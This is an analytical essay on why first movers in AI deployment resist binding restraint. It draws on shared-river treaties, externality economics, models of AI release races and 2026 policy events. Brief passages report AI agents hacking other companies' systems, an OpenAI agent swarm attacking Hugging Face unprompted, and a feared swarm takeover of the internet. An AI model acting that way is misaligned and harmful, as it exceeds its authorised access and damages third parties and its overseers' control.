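# Why first movers in AI deployment resist binding restraint

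## First movers, external harm and binding restraint

Companies that build advanced AI systems decide for themselves, within the law, when to release them. A company that releases a new capability before its rivals may win customers, revenue and influence that are harder to get later. Part of the risk falls on the public, other firms, and countries whose governments had no say in the release. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality and have studied it since the early twentieth century, mostly using pollution as the example.

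When states share a river, the one upstream can divert or pollute the water and keep the benefit while the one downstream suffers the damage. On the usual account, the upstream state therefore resists a binding agreement and the downstream state seeks one. AI may follow the same pattern, with developers that release early opposing binding rules and the people exposed to the harm seeking them. This is disputed, and much of the dispute is about how much of the harm falls on the developer itself and whether its rivals would have to obey the same rule.

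### Who moves first

A first mover is a developer, or the state that hosts it, that releases a capability before its rivals. A follower is a developer or state trying to catch up. First-mover advantage is the extra profit or power that comes from releasing before rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) traces it to patents or secrecy, the difficulty customers have in switching suppliers, and early claims on scarce hardware, data and talent. The paper also acknowledges that AI may offer no such advantage, since a late entrant can copy the leader's research and wait to see what the market wants.

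Being first to release a model is different from having the most capable one. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and had just added another 150 organisations. A developer that restricts access in this way may lead on capability and still leave the general market to whoever sells a weaker model openly.

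The Mythos case also shows that release comes in degrees, and lawyers have had to decide where it starts. The European Union's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "placing on the market" as the first time a company makes a system or general-purpose model available in the Union, paid or free, in the course of business. Under that definition, supplying a few business partners in Europe could plausibly count. The Act uses a separate term, "putting into service", for a system that a company supplies directly to its first user or uses itself.

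An unreleased model earns nothing from sales, though it may speed up the developer's own work, and it can still do damage. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and an agent could do that before its release. This is why a limit on AI may apply to development as well as release.

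Companies and the states that host them also have different incentives. A company weighs its own profits and losses. Its host government also weighs tax revenue and national power, but some of the people exposed to the risk are its citizens. Askell and colleagues point out that private AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a strict national rule may lead countries to compete for their business. A state cannot relocate, but unlike a company, it can sign a treaty.

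### Harm that falls on others

Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. External harm is the part of expected harm that falls on parties other than the developer and that the developer does not have to pay for. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyer. If a court makes the manufacturer compensate an injured pedestrian in full, the harm has still happened to an outsider, but it is no longer external because the manufacturer has to pay for it.

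It is harder to hold anyone responsible for some of the harms AI can cause. Courts in some places use software to estimate the risk that an accused person poses before trial. A bias in the software hurts the accused, who did not choose the software, and has little effect on the court that bought it. Askell and colleagues note that it may also be difficult to hold any one company responsible if people stop trusting what they read online.

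The risk bearers are those who suffer external harm: the public, other firms, and states without leading developers. The group has no sharp boundary. A bank with access to Mythos gains from the model but may also suffer if criminals get a similar one. A large enough accident would also hurt developers' own staff and customers. Askell and colleagues accept that a company will not treat harm to itself or its customers as external, but add that it may still give that harm too little weight.

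In the river comparison, "downstream" means the people who bear the risk. In AI policy it usually describes a firm that builds on somebody else's model, such as a start-up selling a legal assistant built on a large developer's model. The AI Act defines a "downstream provider" as a provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether its own or one supplied under contract by another company. The people who bear the risk and the firms that build on the model can want opposite things from the same rule, since the start-up would often like the new model as soon as possible.

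### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model ready. Releasing it now is worth $10 billion to the developer, and releasing it in a year is worth $6 billion. Early release causes expected harm of $12 billion, which, for simplicity, another year of work would remove. The developer bears a share *s* of this harm through lost customers, lawsuits, fines and damage to its own people and property.

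Early release leaves the developer with 10 − 12*s*, and waiting leaves it with 6. It therefore releases early when

10 − 12*s* > 6, that is, when 4 > 12*s*, or *s* < 1/3.

At *s* = 1/4 the developer bears 3 of the 12 in harm. Early release leaves it with 7 instead of 6, a gain of 1, while everyone else loses 9, so the world is worse off by 8. The developer need not be reckless or misinformed to release early, because it gains even when it estimates the harm correctly.

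A rule that forced the developer to wait would leave it worse off by 1 and spare the others 9, so the two sides might in principle strike a bargain. The developer therefore has only a small reason to oppose the rule, and that reason disappears as *s* rises. At *s* = 1/2, early release would bring the developer a gain of 4 but harm of 6, so it would wait even without a rule.

The host state may weigh early release differently. Suppose the company bears a quarter of the harm and other residents of its country bear another quarter. The state then counts half the harm, and if it also values early release at 4, it would prefer that the company wait. It would have to place some further value on the national lead to prefer early release, as governments often do.

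Defenders of early release would object that the example ignores what users gain from having the model a year sooner. It also holds rivals' behaviour fixed. Part of the drop from 10 to 6 may come from competitors releasing in the meantime, and a rule that held them back as well could make that drop smaller.

### From pledge to treaty

Binding restraint is a limit on development or release that is legally enforceable or carries penalties. Restraints range roughly from weak to strong, and the weakest is a promise that is neither legally enforceable nor backed by penalties.

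The current example of such a pledge in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies agreed to run internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It lacks the force of federal law, sets no penalties and gives the government no new power to block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. It also covers only the companies that signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times.

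The companies have since added dates to the pledge. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and said they "will aim to" have board committees meet by 31 January 2027. None of these steps requires them to postpone a release. Even a pledge to postpone might not hold in the worked example, because keeping it leaves the developer worse off by 1. If the embarrassment of breaking it would hurt the developer less than that, the developer has no selfish reason to keep it.

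A disclosure law makes a company publish or report certain facts and penalises it for failing to. These might include events that the AI Act defines as a "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty is binding, but it changes *s* rather than stopping the release. Askell and colleagues observe that buyers who cannot tell how risky a system is cannot pay less for the riskier one, so better information makes the developer bear some of the harm through lost sales. Disclosure does less for bystanders who would never have bought the system.

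Under a licensing system, a company may not release a system until an authority approves it. The developer no longer makes that choice, so the comparison of 4 with 12*s* no longer decides the outcome. The AI Act's "conformity assessment" is a similar process for demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. In some cases, an outside body does the testing and certification. Licensing depends on the authority's judgment. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who cannot measure a system's risk may be too strict or too lax, and in 2019 they thought the means of measuring it were extremely limited.

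Liability makes the developer pay after the harm has occurred. In the example, the developer waits if the courts raise its expected bill even slightly, from 3 to anything over 4. Liability works less well for rare and very large harms. Expected harm of 12 might be a 1% chance of a loss of 1,200. If the company has only 100, the most it can expect to pay is 1% of 100, or 1. If court awards are the only way the harm reaches it, *s* is one twelfth, and the company releases early however strict the law. Askell and colleagues make the general point that a company whose losses are limited to what it can pay will probably give too little weight to catastrophe. For disasters, a licence may therefore restrain a company more than liability does, so the order of these forms is only approximate.

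A treaty commits states to one another. It is among the strongest forms of restraint because it can reach developers in several countries at once, which no single legislature can do directly. It is also the hardest form of restraint to obtain.

### Why a treaty needs the consent of the state it limits

A domestic law binds the companies it governs whether or not they agree to it. They can lobby against it, challenge it in court or move abroad, but they cannot opt out while they operate in the country. No legislature has the same power over states. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty in force binds its parties, but it creates no obligation for any other state unless that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. *Article 34*, a legal commentary on the Convention, traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. States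 also cannot force one another to sign, since a treaty is void if a state agreed to it under an unlawful threat or use of force.

So fifty states without leading developers could conclude a strict treaty on AI release, but it would not restrict the releases that worry them unless the first mover's host state joined. A legislature can override a reluctant company, but a reluctant host state can stay outside a treaty for as long as it likes. A state that joins can later leave on whatever terms the treaty allows. If the treaty doesn't mention leaving, there is normally no right to leave unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In those cases a state need only give twelve months' notice, which is no longer than the delay at stake in the worked example.

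The Convention covers agreements between states, so companies are not parties. A treaty limiting AI releases would ordinarily have to apply to a developer through its host government, which would pass the necessary domestic law and could not cite its existing laws as an excuse for failing to carry out the treaty.

The consent rule has partial workarounds. A treaty rule can come to bind states outside the treaty if states generally recognise it as customary law. A jurisdiction with a large market can also set terms for foreign companies that want to sell there. The AI Act defines "placing on the market" in terms of the Union market and provides for importers and for representatives of providers based elsewhere, so the EU can regulate what an American company sells in Europe without US consent. However, it cannot use that power to stop the company from releasing the same model in the United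 States.

### Four views of first movers' incentives

Four views compete to explain how first movers behave, or ought to, and each implies something different about who will oppose binding rules.

- Others bear most of the risk, so leading developers and their host states will oppose binding rules, most strongly where their own share of the harm is smallest, while risk bearers ask for them.
- First movers mainly fear being held back alone, so they will oppose a rule that stops at one company or one border and accept a limit that also binds their rivals.
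- Binding rules can protect a lead, so first movers will favour rules that weigh more heavily on followers, and the opposition will come from the followers.
- First movers are right to refuse, because delay also costs the public or hands the lead to someone less careful, so opposition will come as well from people with no stake in the developer's profits, including some of those who bear the risk.

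## The view that first movers resist because others bear the risk

A binding limit would take away a developer's profit from early release but spare it little loss, because others would bear most of the damage. On this view, that is enough to explain why first movers refuse, including the developer in the worked example that bore a quarter of the harm.

A first mover can also resist without refusing outright, by asking for more study, prolonging the talks, or offering a promise in place of a law. It gives up little by making a promise without penalties, and the promise may weaken the demand for anything stronger. People who hold this view would count the White House Accord as such a promise.

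The people who bear the risk gain little from early release to offset their losses, so they ask for a law or treaty with penalties. On this view, if the first mover is a state, it has no reason to sign the treaty.

If the argument is right, a party that moves from causing the harm to suffering it should change its mind about the law.

### The record on shared rivers

The pattern comes from disputes over rivers. In 1894 Mexico complained that American irrigation was draining the Rio Grande and threatening communities along the border. According to *Rivers* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026), US Attorney General Judson Harmon answered that every nation has absolute sovereignty within its own territory, so the United States could take as much of the water as it liked. Downstream states had an opposite doctrine that likewise gave them everything they wanted, since it entitled them to the river's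 full natural flow.

A century later, the UN General Assembly adopted a general law for shared rivers. The *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), or Watercourses Convention, requires its parties to use a shared river equitably, to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to the other countries on it, and to give notice of planned works that might hurt a neighbour. It passed on 21 May 1997 by 103 votes to 3, with 27 abstentions. Some accounts give 106 votes in favour, but the roll call lists 103.

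China, Turkey and Burundi voted against the 1997 UN watercourses convention. All three lie upstream on major rivers: China on the Mekong, Turkey on the Euphrates and Burundi among the headwaters of the Nile. China was planning more dams on the upper Mekong at the time and Turkey had a large development project on the Euphrates, according to *The 1997 United Nations Convention on International Watercourses* (1998), a note in an American law journal.

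Their stated reasons also fit the view. According to the United Nations summary of the debate, China claimed "indisputable sovereignty" over a watercourse within a state's territory and complained of an imbalance between upstream and downstream duties. Turkey objected that the text did not mention sovereignty, and it wanted the right to reasonable use to take priority over the duty not to cause harm. It also objected to the procedure for planned works, which it told the Assembly amounted to a veto, although the 1998 note points out that the articles only suspend a project for a time.

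Several abstentions fit the same pattern. Ethiopia, which supplies most of the Nile water that reaches Egypt, said the text favoured downstream states. It abstained instead of voting against because it hoped the Convention might encourage negotiations. Spain abstained, while Portugal, which is downstream of it on several rivers, sponsored the resolution. Other sponsors included Bangladesh, Syria and the Netherlands, which all receive large rivers from their neighbours.

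Other votes do not fit this view. Egypt and Pakistan depend heavily on rivers that reach them from other countries, yet both abstained. Nepal is upstream of India, yet it was a sponsor. Pakistan's abstention is the easiest to reconcile with the view, because Pakistan wanted protection and part of its complaint was that the Convention was too weak, since it did not provide for disputes to end in a binding decision. China, which the Convention would have restrained, objected that the same provisions were mandatory.

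Egypt is harder to explain. It had also abstained, alongside Ethiopia, in an earlier vote in the working group that drafted the text, according to the United Nations record of that meeting. In the Assembly its delegate insisted that the Convention should leave existing agreements and customary uses unchanged. In a 1959 agreement, Egypt and Sudan had claimed to divide the whole flow of the Nile between themselves, although they contribute almost none of the water. Egypt was downstream, but it had developed the river early and had more to lose from a new rule than the countries upstream.

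Later events on the Nile support this reading. In 2010 the countries of the basin produced a treaty modelled on the Watercourses Convention. According to Criddle and Fox-Decent, seven have signed it, including Ethiopia and Burundi, and four have not, including Egypt and Sudan. Burundi signed although it had voted against the Convention, and Sudan has not signed although it had sponsored the Convention. Neither state's place on the river had changed, so geography cannot explain these reversals. What each state stood to gain or lose from each text is a better guide. If this carries over to AI, we should expect resistance from whoever benefits from present arrangements.

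The 103 votes in favour also overstate the demand for law. Malta and the Maldives voted for the Convention, though they have no shared rivers for it to restrict. Voting for a text does not bind a state, and by February 2025 only forty states had joined, so many that voted for the rules had not accepted them.

The United States did not stick to Harmon's doctrine either. In a 1906 treaty, it promised to deliver 60,000 acre-feet of Rio Grande water to Mexico each year, and Mexico gave up its legal claims over earlier diversions. Here an upstream state accepted a binding limit, but some of the harm had fallen at home. In 1890 Congress had complained that American irrigation was damaging land owned by citizens of both countries. In the terms of the worked example, *s* was well above zero for the United States.

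A later treaty, signed in 1944, required Mexico to deliver water to the United States from its own tributaries. By September 2020, Mexico owed almost a year's worth. When the government said it would deliver the water, thousands of farmers seized a dam and closed the valves to save the water for their orchards. Mexico sent its National Guard to retake the dam, and a protester died in the clashes. The farmers' resistance fits this view, because they stood to lose from the limit. But their government, which had signed the treaty and had other dealings with the United States to consider, enforced the limit against them.

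### Pollution near borders

Votes and speeches may be poor evidence of how states treat a river. In *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers*, Hilary Sigman (2002) studied the pollution itself, using readings from a United Nations network of monitoring stations. She looked at biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic waste such as sewage. Organic waste breaks down as it travels, so towns just upstream of a border send more of the damage abroad than towns far inland, which mostly pollute their own country's water. If governments care less about harm to foreigners, rivers should be dirtier just before they leave a country.

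Sigman found that pollution at stations immediately upstream of an international border was more than 40% above the average at the control stations. This difference reflects how countries behave, which is harder to fake than a position in a debate.

The estimate comes from comparing places, not from an experiment, and border regions may differ from the interior in ways the analysis could not fully account for, such as the kinds of industry they attract. The result is good evidence that countries take less care when others bear the harm, but it does not show whether the same countries fought the treaties that would have made them take more care.

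### Vulnerability and cost

In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta (1994) proposed that a state's position in environmental negotiations depends on how badly the problem harms the state and how much cutting its own pollution would cost. Combining these two factors gives four types of state.

| | Low cost of cutting pollution | High cost of cutting pollution |
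|---|---|---|
| **Badly hurt by the problem** | Pusher: seeks strict rules | Intermediate: pulled both ways |
| **Little hurt by the problem** | Bystander: has little at stake | Dragger: resists strict rules |

This comparison is close to the one in the worked example. The cost of cutting pollution corresponds to the 4 that the developer loses by waiting, and vulnerability corresponds to 12*s*, the harm that the developer itself bears. A dragger is a state that would pay a lot to cut pollution and suffers little harm from it.

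Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the scheme on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and on the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which limits the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain in Europe. States' positions largely matched their types. The two cases differ in who bears the harm. Wind carries sulphur from some countries to others, so part of the harm is a one-way externality, whereas ozone loss also hurts the countries that cause it.

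The scheme predicts little about states that are both badly hurt and expensive to clean up, because it places them in the middle, where almost any behaviour would fit. It would also have wrongly predicted that Egypt would be a pusher in 1997, since Egypt was highly vulnerable and, as the last country on the Nile, had no downstream neighbour to harm. Egypt abstained, which the scheme can explain only if "cost" includes everything a state might lose under a new rule, such as its share under an old treaty, and not just the expense of polluting less.

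Under this scheme, a state without leading AI developers is likely to be a pusher, provided it does not mind waiting for new models. The host state of a first mover is a dragger only if the risk to its own people is small. If a dangerous release would also hurt them badly, the host is an intermediate, and the scheme no longer implies that it will resist. AI risk differs from river pollution largely in how much of the harm could fall on the state where it originates.

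### One developer deciding when to release

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model a race between companies to release an AI product, which has no counterpart in the case of rivers. They begin with a single developer and two periods. The developer has a system that may be unsafe, and can either release it immediately or test it for one period first.

A safe system earns the developer a profit each period it is on the market and also benefits consumers. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released. Society suffers all of the harm, but the developer pays only for the part for which it is liable. Early release reveals for certain whether the system is safe, and the developer can withdraw an unsafe one without further damage. Testing never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only some of the time.

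Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, *t* the probability that the test catches an unsafe one, and *L* the developer's liability. Measure money in units of one period's profit and count the two periods equally. Releasing now is then worth 2(1 − *p*) − *pL* to the developer. Testing first is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *t*)*L*, because the developer earns one period's profit and pays only if the test misses the danger. If the test is good enough for waiting to be a serious option, the developer releases early when

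1 − *p* > *ptL*.

The left side is the extra period of profit from a safe system, and the right side is the liability that a test would have avoided.

Society makes the same comparison with different amounts. It counts the benefit to consumers, *C*, as well as the profit, and it counts the whole harm, *D*, in place of the liability. Early release is best for society when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *C*) > *ptD*.

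The two conditions agree at every level of risk when *D* is (1 + *C*) times *L*. In terms of externalities, Choi and colleagues say the developer's timing is right when external harm divided by liability equals consumer benefit divided by profit.

Suppose that in each period a safe system earns the developer $1 billion and gives consumers $3 billion of benefit, and that an unsafe one does $8 billion of harm. If the developer is liable for $2 billion of that harm, others bear the remaining $6 billion. The condition holds because the harm to others is three times the developer's liability, and the benefit to consumers is three times the developer's earnings. With a test that catches three in four unsafe systems, both the developer and society would choose early release if the risk was below 40% and testing if it was above.

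With liability of only $1 billion, the developer releases early at any risk up to about 57%. At a risk of 50%, early release is worth $500 million to the developer and waiting is worth $375 million. For society as a whole, early release is worth nothing and waiting is worth $1 billion. Liability of $4 billion is too high, because the developer starts waiting once the risk passes 25%, although society would still prefer early release up to 40%.

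The simple version of the argument leaves out the benefits that go to others. In the example, a developer that bears only a quarter of the harm still deploys at the right time, because it also captures only a quarter of the benefit. External harm makes a developer deploy too early when others bear a larger share of the harm than they receive of the benefit. Anyone who holds the view therefore has to account for what users gain as well as the harm.

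### Two developers in a race

Choi and colleagues then add an identical competitor. If both companies release at the same time, they split the market, and each pays half the liability if its system is unsafe. If one releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives. That extra share is the first-mover advantage. The two systems may also be similar, so one is more likely to be safe if the other is.

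The main cases are those in which releasing an untested system loses money on average in the first period. If the test is perfect, the two companies would earn the most combined profit by both waiting, but each may still release early to get ahead of the other. The gain from releasing first is the probability that both systems are safe, multiplied by the extra share of second-period profit that the early company keeps. If only one system is safe, releasing first brings no advantage, because the company with the safe system has the market to itself anyway.

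Suppose the liability is $1 billion, equal to one period's profit, and the systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. The risk is 55%, and a company that goes first keeps 80% of the market. Under the formulas, an untested release then loses an average of $100 million in the first period, since 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Preemption gains 0.45 × 0.30, or $135 million. The gain is larger than the loss, so each company does better by releasing early whatever the other does.

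The table gives each company's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars. The middle column covers this case, and the right-hand column covers a riskier one in which there is a 60% chance that the systems are unsafe, the test catches three in four unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps only 60% of the market.

| What the companies do | Large advantage, perfect test | Small advantage, imperfect test |
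|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 225 | 69 |
| Both release early | 175 | 100 |
| This one releases early, the other waits | 260 | 40 |
| This one waits, the other releases early | 90 | 160 |

In the middle column, a company whose rival waits can raise its profit from 225 to 260 by releasing early. If its rival releases early, the company earns 175 by doing the same and 90 by waiting. Both therefore release early, although each would have earned 225 if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

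A smaller advantage can stop the race. If the first mover keeps 70% of the market instead of 80%, preemption gains a company only $90 million, which is less than the $100 million it loses by releasing alone but more than the $50 million each loses when they release together. Each company then releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to fear of missing out. At 60%, the gain is $45 million, less than either loss, so both companies wait.

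A race is more likely when the two systems are similar, because similar systems tend to be safe together and the lead matters only when both are safe. If the two risks were independent in the case with the 80% share, the chance that both systems are safe would fall from 45% to about 20%, and the gain from preemption would fall to roughly $60 million. A race would then depend on fear of missing out. Choi and colleagues think such similarity is already common because many AI products are built on a few underlying models.

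### When companies hold back

The right-hand column shows the opposite problem. A company earns the most, 160, by waiting while its rival releases early. It lets the rival take the loss and learns from the result whether its own, very similar system is safe. Both companies reason this way, so neither goes first and each earns 69. If both had released early, each would have earned 100. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers are always eager to be first.

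In the model, when liability equals one period's profit and the two periods count equally, both companies release at once if the risk is below 50%, which also maximises their joint profit. Above 50%, for a first mover that keeps 80% of the market, a race to the bottom can occur at risks of up to about 62%. From there to about 73%, the typical problem is insufficient entry. Above 73%, neither company releases in the first period, and they would make the same choice if they acted together.

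In the first two regimes, whether the problem occurs depends on how reliable the test is and how similar the systems are. The regime boundaries assume that when both companies releasing and both waiting are stable outcomes, the companies settle on the one that pays them more. Without that assumption, races driven by fear of missing out can also occur in the regime of insufficient entry.

"Insufficient" here means too little early release to maximise the companies' joint profit, but the public may be no worse off. In the right-hand column, with the earlier figures of $8 billion for the harm and $3 billion for the benefit to consumers, society loses an average of $1.6 billion if both companies release early. If both wait, it loses $0.5 billion. Choi and colleagues show more generally that society does best with no early release when the harm is large enough, unless the second period counts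 for much more than the first. The companies' reluctance to go first can therefore protect people whose interests they have ignored.

### From releasing early to opposing a rule

This view holds that developers gain by releasing early and therefore oppose binding rules. The claim about opposing rules goes beyond the model, which covers only the timing of release. Its companies do not lobby, vote or negotiate, and Choi and colleagues make no claim about which laws they would support. The modeled companies' profits nevertheless indicate what a self-interested company would want.

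In the race in the middle column, both companies release early and each earns 175. A rule that made both wait would raise each company's profit to 225, but a rule that made only one wait would cut that company's profit to 90 and give it good reason to fight. Choi and colleagues note that the companies would only need to coordinate, not pay each other, to reach the outcome that is best for them jointly. A binding rule is one way to coordinate. The step therefore fails in this case, because the companies release early but would still be better off under a rule against early release that covered both.

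The result changes if the companies' liability is halved to $500 million and everything else stays the same. Both still release early, but each now earns about 313, and a rule that made both wait would cut this to 225, so both would have reason to oppose it. Society would gain greatly from the same rule. With the same $8 billion harm and $3 billion consumer benefit, early release by both is worth −$0.8 billion to society, while waiting is worth $1.8 billion. This is the situation the view describes, in which any binding limit hurts the companies even though the public needs one.

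Each company would prefer that both wait if liability is above about $820 million, roughly a tenth of the harm, and that both release if it is lower. The exact figure means little because it depends on invented numbers, but the example shows why a developer's own share of the harm matters so much. The view is most convincing for harms that developers almost never bear, and it weakens well before they have to pay for everything.

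A company that was sure its rival could not release until the second period would be worse off under a rule that made both wait, even at the higher liability. It would earn 225 under the rule and 260 by releasing early. Neither company in the model can be sure of this, because the two are identical and either can release in the first period. Real companies differ, and some may believe that their rivals cannot catch up in time. Those companies have the clearest motive to resist a limit on everyone, but only as long as they trust their lead.

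## The view that first movers would accept limits that also bind their rivals

In the race that Choi and colleagues modelled, a company could gain from a rule that made both companies wait, but lose from one that bound only that company. People who hold this view think leading AI developers are usually in that position and object to a limit mainly when it doesn't bind their rivals.

If so, a first mover should do a little on its own and ask for much more from a law.

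### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He used "pacing" to mean improving AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, not halting training (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons to do this now. The first was that companies had begun using AI to build the next generation of AI, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, which would harm Anthropic as well as everyone else.

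Anthropic promised to act alone on only one part of Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work. Limits on the rate of progress would require cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, and a slowdown that included China would require diplomacy. This division fits the view because a company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and staff time, whereas one that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

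Dario Amodei preferred legal limits to voluntary commitments. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes a passage in which he called regulation of all the leading American developers the most effective method, because it also covers those who would not cooperate voluntarily. Since laws take time, he wanted companies to set joint standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

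A private agreement also has a legal problem. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which US antitrust law forbids. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so a company that wants its rivals to slow down may need the government to order or permit the slowdown. Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal standards but said his company need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption.

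Rivals abroad are harder to bind. Amodei proposed a ladder of agreements with governments such as China's, starting with a ban on uses like making biological weapons. The next steps were tests before release, then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and finally a substantial slowdown of all AI development or even a pause. He also wanted tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, so that China would not overtake the United States because of a slowdown. An American developer can thus seek a treaty that limits both it and its foreign rival, or export controls that hold back only the rival. If the controls work well enough, the developer may accept a domestic limit without a treaty.

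### What Anthropic has done alone

In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for binding rules on every leading developer. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the standards could endanger the public. The rules would let regulators block a model's release, a training run or even internal use.

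Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new, more capable model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's current wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it says it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

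The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. No rival had agreed to match the delay, which counts against the view that first movers never slow down alone. But Anthropic had its own uses for the time, including better protecting the new model against theft. Rivals also cannot rely on Anthropic to continue its voluntary measures, which Amodei described as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI.

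### The open letter

Amodei borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter of July 2026, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list posted online (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total later reached 1,386.

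Employees of the leading AI companies signed the letter, but the companies themselves did not. An engineer may worry more about a disaster than about the firm's lead. The request was also modest, since governments could pay for tools to check a limit without ever agreeing to one. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people inside these firms want a way to slow down together, but much weaker evidence of what their employers would accept.

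### Why companies race at a loss

Amodei blames commercial incentives for what he calls a race to the bottom. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such a race between companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

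The result depends on how many companies take part. If more of them share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

Beyond a critical number of companies, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative for each of them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that drops out still suffers if another causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

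Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company $50 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $100 billion. The expected prize is then $70 billion, and each company's expected loss from catastrophe is $15 billion. With four equally matched companies, each one's share of the expected prize is $17.5 billion, so each expects to gain $2.5 billion. With five, the share falls to $14 billion, and each expects to lose $1 billion. A company that drops out expects to lose $15 billion if the rest carry on and the danger stays the same, so each of the five would gain if everyone stopped but would lose more by stopping alone.

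These invented figures simplify the problem by holding the risk at 30% however many companies compete. In the study, the risk also rises with the number of companies. The example still shows how a company can race while asking for a law against racing. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about executives who warn of catastrophe while spending billions on AI. He says firms may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

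The four companies in the example would still oppose a complete ban, since each expects to gain 2.5 from the race. They might accept a milder rule that made everyone spend more on safety. Which rule suits them also depends on the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, so a cap on computing power might increase the risk.

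### Two firms and a safety threshold

Companies can also adjust their speed as they watch each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without any law. In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress.

A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, and it rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow as the leader gets further ahead of the threshold. After a pause, the risk remains until safety catches up with the capability already built. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused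 it.

Before a disaster, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profit at the rate

e^(α*A* − β*B*).

A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, moving at the threshold's speed, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they run no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate, and both firms prefer racing only if the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time, is below that difference. The true hazard may rise as the race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give the race the same value.

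If a firm's rival will race whatever happens, the rival's progress hurts the firm equally whether the firm races or slows to the threshold's speed. By slowing, the firm therefore gives up (1 − *g*)α. This is more than it would give up if its rival slowed too, so the hazard must be higher to make slowing worthwhile.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is a stable outcome and permanent pacing from a level start is not.
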